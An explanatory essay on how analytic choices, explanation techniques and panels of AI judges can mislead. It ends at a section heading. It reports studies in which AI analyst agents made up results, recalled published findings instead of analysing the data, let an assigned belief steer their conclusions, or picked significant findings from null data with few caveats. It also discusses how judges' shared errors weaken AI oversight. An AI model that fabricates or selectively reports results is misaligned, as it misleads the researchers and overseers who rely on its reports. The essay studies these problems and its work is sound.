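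Suppose a model predicts that a drug raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points for younger patients and lowers it by 10 points for older ones, and that the two groups are equally large. Three techniques give different results for this model, and all three are correct. The partial dependence profile for the drug is flat, because the effects cancel. Shuffling the record of who took the drug makes the predictions worse, so the drug looks important. A local explanation for a 30-year-old attributes 10 points of the predicted chance of survival to the drug.

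Since most real datasets contain related predictors or effects that vary between people, such disagreements should be common. An analyst should first work out which question each technique answers. If two techniques answer the same question and still disagree, the analyst can test both on simulated data with a known answer to see which one is wrong.

Another check is to build a new model from the explanation. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a talk by Rudin, describes an opaque model that predicted breast cancer from mammograms. Rudin's team concluded that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts. They built a much simpler model based explicitly on those differences, and it performed nearly as well. The simpler model's performance shows that asymmetry is useful for prediction but, because of the Rashomon effect, doesn't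 prove that the first model worked the same way.

Some artefacts appear no matter which technique is used to explain a model. Sankaran describes a model that Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could decide whom to admit. The model predicted a *lower* risk for patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Any accurate model of those records would probably learn the same pattern, and any good explanation technique would show it. Recognizing the danger of sending asthma patients home required knowing how the hospitals had treated them, which comparing explanations, or even whole models, could not have revealed.

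### Naming the feared artefact first

Before running a second technique, an analyst should write down which artefact they fear and whether the second technique would reproduce it. For the cases above, the notes might look like this:

| Feared artefact | Check that would probably reproduce it | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| The map exaggerates a gap | Clustering on the same neighbour graph | Distances in the original data |
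| The program has made clusters out of noise | Testing the clusters on the genes that defined them | The same procedure on shuffled data |
| The program has broken up a continuous process | Another run with a new seed | Artificial data with a gradient but no groups |
| The model chose arbitrarily between similar predictors | Shuffling each predictor again in the same model | Importance across all the good models |
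| The records reflect past treatment | Another model trained on the same records | Information about who received which treatment |

The notes should also include what result would count against the pattern. Without that, an analyst who believes in the two islands can treat a gap on the PCA plot as confirmation and dismiss an overlap as a limitation of PCA. If no result from a check would change the analyst's mind, they need a different check.

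## Many defensible analyses of one dataset

An analyst who has settled on a technique still has many smaller decisions to make. Suppose researchers offer tutoring to a randomly chosen half of a group of pupils to find out whether it raises test scores. They have to decide which pupils to leave out, which test to use as the outcome, whether to adjust for earlier grades, how to handle missing scores, which statistical model to fit and how to test for significance. If each of these six choices has three reasonable options, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible analyses, and a seventh such choice would triple that number.

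Numbers like these are realistic. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) ask whether a futures market has become more efficient over time. Seven common choices, with two to five options each, give 1,440 ways to answer the question.

Unlike the models behind the Rashomon effect, which all predict the same outcome, these analyses may use different outcomes and different people, so nobody can rank them by how well they fit. A published paper usually reports one of them, perhaps with a few extra checks. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken compared the many possible analyses to a garden of forking paths. Researchers who make each choice after looking at the data can end up with a false positive even if they run only one analysis.

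### Many analysts or one multiverse

In a *many-analyst project*, the organisers give several people the same data and question, and each person analyses the data as they think best. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known case in which 29 teams investigated whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

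Such a project shows what competent people actually do. But it is expensive, so most datasets get only a few analysts, who may all overlook a reasonable option. The organisers usually see only the analysis each team reports, not the ones it tried and dropped. Two teams also typically differ on several choices at once, so it is hard to tell which choice made their results differ.

*Multiverse analysis* means running all reasonable combinations of analytic choices on one dataset and reporting the spread of results. A single team can do this, and it can change one choice while holding the others fixed. But the team can include only the options it has thought of, and a fixed list can leave out many. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the decisions in 207 AI-written analyses of the red-card data into 21 categories, but *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that a third of the 1,120 decisions fitted none of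 them.

A multiverse also contains combinations that no sensible person would report. On market efficiency, the middle 80% of human teams' estimates spanned 27 percentage points. When Huang and colleagues replaced each team's analysis with the closest combination on a standard list, the range grew to almost 14,000 points. They suggest that human teams may have tuned their handling of outliers to remove extreme estimates, which isn't possible with a fixed list.

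For the same reason, the share of analyses that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. If tutoring seems to work on only one of three tests, a third of the analyses support it. Adding two near-copies of that test would raise the share to three fifths without adding any new information about tutoring.

### A hundred published claims, reanalysed

Early many-analyst projects may have chosen questions on which people were likely to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, instead took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They picked one claim from each study and gave each claim, with its paper and original data, to at least five reanalysts. In all, 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses.

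To compare results from different statistical tests, the researchers converted them where possible to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For example, if test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and tutored pupils average 3 points more than other pupils, *d* is 0.2. The researchers counted an estimate as matching the original if the two differed by at most 0.05, or three quarters of a point in this example.

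| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses within 0.05 of the original *d* | 34% |
| Reanalyses within 0.20 of the original *d* | 57% |
| Reanalyses reaching the same conclusion | 74% |
| Reanalyses finding no effect or an inconclusive result | 24% |
| Reanalyses finding the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims on which every reanalyst reached the original conclusion | 34% |

Reanalysts agreed about conclusions much more often than about effect sizes because a conclusion requires only that the effect has the right direction and is clear enough to report. If the original *d* is 0.43 and a reanalyst gets 0.35, the effect sizes count as different, but both analysts will probably say that the effect exists.

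Two analyses can also produce nearly the same effect size but lead to different conclusions. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of a small *d* is about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.20 is just significant (p = 0.046) but one of 0.17 is not (p = 0.089). Some of the 24% may be near misses of this kind, and very few reanalyses reversed the direction of an effect. The results are therefore more worrying for a government deciding whether tutoring is worth its cost than for a psychologist asking whether it helps at all.

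The disagreements were concentrated in some of the claims. If each reanalysis had independently had a 74% chance of matching the original conclusion, all five would have matched for about 22% of claims, but they matched for 34%. All five matched for nearly half of the claims from experiments, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. This makes sense, since an experimenter has fewer variables to choose from and less confounding to adjust for.

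Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the disagreements. Reanalysts who rated their own statistical expertise more highly were no more likely to match the original result, and peer reviewers' ratings of the analyses didn't explain the differences. Large samples didn't reduce the disagreements either, since analysts with more data still face the same choices.

Effects were usually smaller in the reanalyses. The average *d* fell from 0.73 to 0.49, and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues say that the original researchers may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Some shrinkage was likely in any case, because every claim in the sample rested on a statistically significant result. An analysis that happens to give a large estimate is more likely to reach significance, and other analyses of the same data will then tend to give smaller estimates.

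The percentages are only a rough guide to the wider literature. Reanalysts had read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its method, although some may have wanted to find something new. The researchers also left out studies whose data they couldn't get or whose published results they couldn't reproduce, and those studies may well be less reliable. Five analysts per claim are too few to show the full range of reasonable results.

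### AI analysts

AI agents can now run a many-analyst project in an afternoon. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four models that newer ones have since overtaken. Their three questions were the red-card question, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. They fixed the quantity to be estimated so that agents couldn't disagree merely because they were measuring different things.

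A separate AI auditor read the record of each run and passed 67% of the runs. In pilot runs, some agents had made up results, and others had recalled the published findings on red cards instead of analysing the data. The analyses that passed still varied widely, and those about television news differed even in the direction of the effect.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but telling it to look for support made a large one. Depending on the question, the share of agents that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the sceptical ones. The auditor rejected over half of the runs with instructions to seek support and just over a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

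Huang and colleagues compared AI analysts with people. Their human results came from a project that Menkveld and others published in 2024, in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses on 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-5.2 and collected 158 sets of results. The table shows the estimates for three of the six hypotheses, as percentage changes per year.

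| Quantity | Median, AI | Median, human | Width of middle half, AI | Width of middle half, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Share of client trades made with market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The AI estimates were usually less spread out than the human ones, though not in the last row. The model kept making the same choices. It mostly estimated trends by fitting a straight line, hardly ever used daily data, and rarely removed outliers or the opening and closing periods of the trading day. Three other OpenAI models behaved similarly.

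Across 158 runs of this model, the middle half of the estimates for trading volume fell within a tenth of a point. This agreement doesn't make the answer nearly certain. The runs had the same analytic tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many reasonable answers there are. Huang and colleagues call departures from human practice "AI errors", though they accept that some of the human choices may be worse.

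The set-up may also explain part of the difference. The trading data were confidential, so the model wrote its code from a description of them and revised the code only if it crashed or gave incomplete results. The model could not go back and look for outliers after an absurd estimate, as a person could.

### When an assigned belief steers the conclusion

Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested whether giving an AI agent a belief could steer its analysis without any instruction to find support for that belief (*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, July 2026). They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent received the same survey data, a short paragraph stating a view for or against immigration, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. The researchers repeated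 the test with questions about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

The reports leaned towards the assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views who analysed the same survey. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes.

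The records of each run show how this happened. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results. An agent with the anti-immigration belief took a small negative estimate as evidence for its view. An agent with the opposite belief saw a similar estimate, blamed it on differences between countries, and tried models that would remove those differences. The two sides' results moved further apart with each round, and the gap widened again when the agents picked a model to report.

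An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rated 40 of them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). These pass rates are good evidence that an ordinary reader wouldn't spot the steering, but weaker evidence that the analyses were equally sound. The reviewers read summaries of the methods instead of the code, and the human reviewers agreed with each other only weakly.

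The steering may not work on newer models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran the immigration experiment in November, after correcting a data file that had assigned some respondents to the wrong country. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got nearly the same result as Miao and colleagues. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. They did not rerun the other three questions.

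### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the results that acceptable analyses of the same data could have produced. It is twice the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one, or at least as low, whichever share is smaller. A p-value instead measures how often new data, under the same analysis, would give a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.

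Suppose that 200 analyses of the tutoring data pass review and a paper reports a *d* of 0.35. If only 6 of the 200 give 0.35 or more, the share is 3% and the m-value is 0.06. If 60 do, the m-value is 0.6 and the reported result is unremarkable.

To get the other analyses, Miao and colleagues use AI agents with opposing and neutral beliefs, and keep every fitted model that passes review. On immigration, 4,392 analyses passed, and 71% of them had negative estimates. A run in which an agent fit about 100 models cost $1.68, far less than recruiting another team of researchers.

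They then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If those had been random draws from the same set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, including 40% of the statistically significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another explanation is that people and AI agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model the agents never tried, and in the finance project human estimates usually varied more than the AI ones. Human results would then often fall in the tails of an AI distribution even if nobody had selected them.

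A low m-value also doesn't show that a result is wrong. Suppose 196 of the 200 analyses ignore an important confounder, and the other 4 adjust for it and give the 4 lowest estimates. Those four have m-values of 0.04 or less, but they are more credible than the rest. The m-value is most useful for prompting researchers to ask why a result is unusual.

### Giving weight to poor analyses

The confounder example illustrates a general objection to pooling, which is that counting or averaging all the analyses in a set gives the poor ones as much weight as the good ones. In the tutoring trial, an analyst might leave out pupils who were offered tutoring but missed most of the sessions. That compares the keenest pupils in one group with all the pupils in the other, making tutoring look better than it is. If this is one of three options for exclusions, it affects 243 of the 729 analyses.

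The usual reply is to screen the analyses for validity first, as the AI auditors and reviewers did. Screening removes clear mistakes such as invented results, but it is less reliable where experts disagree about what is a mistake, and the analyses that pass may still vary a lot in quality. Forecasters can weight models by their past errors, but nobody knows the true effect of tutoring, so weights here would depend on judgement. Aczel and colleagues caution against blanket rules for combining different analyses of one dataset.

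A screener who sees the results may also look harder for faults in analyses whose results they dislike. In another part of their study, Gunsilius and colleagues sensibly removed the estimates and p-values from the agents' code before a second model reviewed it.

Even a perfect screen may leave analyses that answer different questions. In the immigration data, analyses using the number of immigrants already living in a country gave mostly negative results, while those using recent migration gave mostly positive ones. Both could be right, since people may react differently to long-settled neighbours and to new arrivals, and an average of the two results would then describe neither reaction.

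### Choosing the welcome result

A researcher with many analyses to choose from can nearly always find one they like. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a job programme that had no effect on anything, then asked AI agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" from each dataset. A single test planned in advance would be significant in about 5% of such datasets. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant finding in 98% of them, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

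Nobody had told the agents to cheat. The trials measured nine outcomes at two points in time. If those 18 tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time, and the agents could also look at subgroups. About half of Claude Opus 5.5's reports of significant findings included a warning near the start that the finding failed a stricter test or could be due to chance, compared with only 1% of GPT-6-Luna's.

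The m-value can miss this kind of selection, because a result the agent chose for its significance can still be quite typical of the available analyses. In another test, GPT-6-Luna tried all six available measures of support for welfare and reported the one with the clearest link to immigration, with a p-value of 0.012. The m-value was 0.23, because many other analyses gave results at least as strong.

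Gunsilius and colleagues detect the selection by running the agent again on random parts of the data. For each part, they first check whether the original analysis would still give a p-value as low as 0.012. The agent chose that analysis again in 79 of 500 runs when it did, but in only 32 of 500 when it didn't. The agent was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to pick the analysis when it gave a p-value that low as it was overall. Multiplying the p-value by that factor corrects it to 0.030.

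On the simulated trials with no effects, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98% to about 5%, but it also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect half the time, while a test fixed in advance would have detected one 79% of the time. The method also works only for agents that researchers can restart with no memory of the previous run, so it can't be used with human analysts.

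### Running and reporting the whole set

It is easier to prevent selection than to correct for it. Before seeing any results, the tutoring researchers should write down exactly what they want to know and list the reasonable options for each choice. They should ask outsiders, or AI models from several companies, to add options they have missed. Registering the list publicly makes it harder to change later. Registering just one analysis would also stop them from picking a favourite afterwards, but, as Aczel and colleagues point out, it wouldn't show whether other reasonable analyses would give similar results.

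Someone who hasn't seen the results should then remove the analyses that can't answer the question, such as those that leave out pupils who skipped their tutoring, and record the reason for each removal. The researchers run and publish every remaining analysis. If AI agents did the work, Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

Suppose that only three choices with two options each survive the screening, and that the eight analyses give these values of *d*:

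| Outcome | Unadjusted, missing scores dropped | Unadjusted, missing scores estimated | Adjusted, missing scores dropped | Adjusted, missing scores estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National test | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| School's own test | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

To find which choice matters, the researchers average the results for each option. Adjusting for earlier grades lowers the average by 0.04, and estimating the missing scores lowers it by about 0.03. Switching from the school's own test to the national one lowers it by 0.20. The average of all eight results, 0.21, is a poor estimate of the effect on either test.

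The researchers should report both rows and try to find out why they differ. The tutors may have taught the kind of question that appears on the school's test, in which case the national test is a better guide to what the pupils can now do. Comparing the pupils' scores on topics the tutors covered with those on topics the tutors didn't cover would help to show whether this happened.

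## Panels of AI judges and their shared errors

Miao and colleagues used an *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, to review analyses that other language models had written. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use AI judges to compare models, filter training data and supply the rewards used to train new models. They often use several judges at once and trust a verdict more when the judges agree, but the extra trust is justified only if the judges tend to make mistakes on different cases.

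### Why models grade models

People use AI models as judges mainly because of cost. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which made the practice popular, points out that human ratings are expensive and that open-ended questions usually have no reference answer for a simple program to check. In that study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, which *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes as comparable to the agreement between two people.

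A single judge has biases that distort its grades. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models, where a family is one developer's line of related models. Judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers being compared changed the winner 55% of the time.

A panel of judges from several model families should be fairer, because each judge favours a different candidate and these preferences partly cancel. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024. According to the summary in *Who judges the judges?* (2026), their panel of smaller models matched human judgement better than one large model did, at a seventh of the cost.

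Combining AI judges doesn't cancel out preferences they all share. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), doctors could not score every diagnosis, so the researchers used a jury of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three agreed closely, and the jury was consistently stricter than the panels of human experts. The researchers could detect this strictness only because they had 300 expert scores to compare with.

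### False agreement between two judges

Suppose two judges check the same set of false claims. Judge 1 wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them and judge 2 a share *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term *false agreement* for the share that both accept:

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

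This rearranges the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two errors is the rate at which both occur minus *p*₁*p*₂, and the correlation is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose judge 1 accepts 10% of false claims and judge 2 accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both judges accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors are positively correlated, that rate rises by the correlation coefficient times 6.5 percentage points, which is √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95). They can't both accept more than 5% of false claims, because judge 2 accepts only that many.

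| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of judge 2's errors that judge 1 exposes by disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

With these error rates, the correlation between the two judges' errors can't exceed 0.69, even if judge 1 makes every mistake that judge 2 makes. Even at a correlation of 0.3, judge 1 makes about half of the same errors as judge 2, the better judge, so comparing their verdicts doesn't reveal those errors.

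### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option. They compared every pair of models within each of two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

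Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%. If both are right on 58%, both are wrong on 18%. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the judge gives the weaker model a score of 58 + 10.8, or about 69%. A stronger model that is right on 90% might be right together with the judge on 78% and wrong together with it on 8%. With the same rate of matching wrong answers, it would score about 83%. The two models' scores would then differ by 14 points, although their real accuracy differs by 30. In the actual data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

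*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are, adjusting for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

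Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects the models' real ability, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for their accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

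Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They warn that people will rely on AI judges most when models become too capable for humans to check, which is also when the judges may share the most blind spots.

Questions with a wrong answer key could explain part of this trend. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so these questions account for a growing share of the answers marked wrong. Wrong keys would not explain why judges favour models similar to themselves after controlling for accuracy.

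### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

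The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

The panel's majority vote scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual weaknesses but made their errors independently, the vote would have scored about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

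The test was hard for the judges because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. A judge that sides with 45 people against 50 counts as wrong. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Simulated panels of ten people drawn from the human labels had effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 across the three datasets.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used sentence pairs from the same sources and got 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes from 32 judges. Asking the same judge repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

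Researchers who treat each vote as a separate observation will be too confident. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeatedly drew 100 comparisons, each judged by the same ten models, and tested whether one set of answers was better. The result was significant in 79% of tests when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each comparison as one observation.

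### Do judges from different families help?

Choosing judges from different companies is the usual way to seek independence, but it is unreliable. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model and a Gemma model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. The large Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, errors were more similar within families than between them, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.34.

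Gorbett and colleagues studied how much it helps to lower the correlation between models' errors. They tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

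The formula shows why the fall was so small. Among the three families with more than one model, the product of the error rates and the correlation each contributed 4.9% to false agreement within families. Between families, the correlation contributed less, at 3.8%, but the product contributed slightly more, at 5.1%. Individual pairs of models varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two judges come from different families is a poor guide to how many errors they share.

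### What a pair of contradictory claims can certify

Measuring false agreement normally requires someone who knows which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that works without that knowledge. An auditor pairs each claim with another that contradicts it, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks the judges about each claim separately.

In one example, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that 61 is larger. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two judges accept both, they have accepted the same false claim, and the auditor can be certain of this without working out which claim it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

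In every row of this table, both judges have accepted the false claim ("larger").

| Judge 1 accepts | Judge 2 accepts | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | The judges share an error |
| Both claims | "Larger" only | Judge 1 has made an error, but judge 2 may be right |
| "Larger" only | "Larger" only | Nothing, because two correct judges would be just as consistent |

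Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false. They both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so their rate of false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true claim. An auditor who doesn't know which claims are true can confirm only those 6 cases, because accepting both claims in a pair must be a mistake. The auditor can't put a useful upper limit on the remaining false agreement, since in the other pairs every claim that both judges accept could be false.

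How much false agreement the check certifies depends on the kind of judge. With the models' plain answers, it certified 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, largely because many of the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. After the researchers adjusted for this tendency, it certified 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it certified as little as 5% on one dataset, because the training had made the probes consistent. Judges may therefore do well on this check because they are accurate or only because they don't contradict themselves. The guarantee also fails if both claims in a pair are true.

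If a judge comparing two answers prefers whichever comes first, both before and after their order is swapped, one of its verdicts must be wrong. Two judges with this bias will both be wrong when the worse answer comes first. If both judges prefer the worse answer in either order, perhaps because it is longer, swapping the order won't reveal their error.

### Varied judges or accurate ones?

Kohli concludes that panels need models that process information in different ways. Gorbett and colleagues advise measuring both accuracy and shared errors, and their results show why variety alone is not enough. On a set of short factual claims, the pair of models with the least correlated errors had a false agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. The least correlated pair consisted of weaker models, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

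Data from Hossain and colleagues show both sides of the choice. They compared six frontier judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with five small open models on 400 pairs of answers. The frontier judges were wrong on 11% of pairs on average and the open ones on 34%. Putting these averages and the average correlations into the formula gives a rough picture of a typical pair of judges:

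| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two frontier | 0.44 | 5.5% | 11% |
| Two open | 0.20 | 16.0% | 36% |
| One of each | 0.07 | 4.8% | 35% |

Two open judges have much less correlated errors than two frontier judges, but they are both wrong on the same case three times as often. A mixed pair, with one judge of each kind, lets through slightly fewer errors than the frontier pair, but it disagrees on about a third of all cases, which somebody then has to settle. The mixed pair may be worthwhile if a person reviews every disagreement and an undetected error would do serious harm. Without that review, adding a second judge that is wrong a third of the time helps little.

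The results of voting also depend on how much the judges differ in accuracy. On those 400 pairs, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of all 11 judges scored 91.5%, although its effective number was twice that of the six frontier judges. On 300 questions about safety, the three frontier judges averaged only 71%, not far above the open models' 65%, and the panel of 11 did better than the panel of three, with 71.3% against 68.0%. The panels differed by 7 pairs and 10 questions, which is weak evidence on its own, but the results fit Chen's finding that mixing models helps when they are about equally good.

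Li and colleagues tested the choice on a larger scale by scoring every possible panel of five or seven of their 32 judges on four datasets. In all eight cases, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones made the panel more accurate and more varied. The judges they removed ranked in the top six but duplicated each other's errors. However, accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, or 1 to 11 items out of 1,000, and the researchers picked each panel from thousands using the same items on which they scored it.

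An accurate judge is therefore the better choice when its lead is large and has been measured on the same task. Among judges of similar accuracy, the one whose errors overlap least with the rest adds the most. Often nobody knows which judge is best. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether summaries stuck to their sources and one of the weakest at judging whether they were complete. A panel protects against picking the wrong judge, and it is sometimes more accurate than its best member. In *SynthAVE*, the panel was more accurate than any of its 21 judge set-ups alone, even though their effective number was only 2.6.

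### What answer keys and human labels add

Measuring accuracy or shared errors requires some correct answers, and one way to get them is to create tasks with an answer key. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and used a panel of judges to decide whether AI reviews had found them. The judges only had to match each review against a list of the planted errors, and their verdicts had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93. When they had to decide without a list whether other criticisms in the reviews were valid, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.58. Agreement is more trustworthy in the first task because the list comes from outside the panel.

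Where no key exists, people can label a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple way to use their labels, called prediction-powered inference:

corrected score = judge's average on all items − average of (judge − human) on the labelled items

Suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People grade a random sample of 200 and pass 74%, while the judge passes 82% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high, so the corrected score is 72%. A panel of judges with the same bias would have reported about 80%, however many members it had.

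The correction also reduces the number of human labels needed. If the judge and the people disagree on 12% of the sample, the standard error of the corrected score is about 2.4 points, compared with about 3.2 for the 200 human labels alone. People would have to label about 340 answers to get the same standard error without the judge. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

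Researchers who use an AI judge to compare two systems need human labels for both, because the judge may be biased towards one of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests a plain-writing feature with a judge that rewards length. Plain writing is shorter, so the judge's scores show no benefit. Correcting the scores with human labels for both versions shows that the feature helps. The correction fixes the averages but doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong, so it can't be used to clean training data.

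Errors in human labels can look like errors that the judges share. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judges all disagreed with a human vote on 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, they would have coincided on only 3.5%. But each comparison had only one user's vote, and if that user preferred the worse answer, three good judges would all have disagreed. When the researchers averaged many votes to decide which of two systems was better, the judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs. Having several people label each item in a small sample would help show how much of the 15.8% came from the judges.

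## Different kinds of evidence about a learned system

Even a perfect judge can only determine whether an answer is right. Anyone who wants to deploy a *learned system*, one whose behaviour comes from training on data, also needs to know how it will behave on cases nobody has tried. Nobody wrote its rules, so engineers can't read them as they would an ordinary program's. They have to infer its behaviour from several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead them in a different way.

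### Six kinds of evaluation and their artefacts

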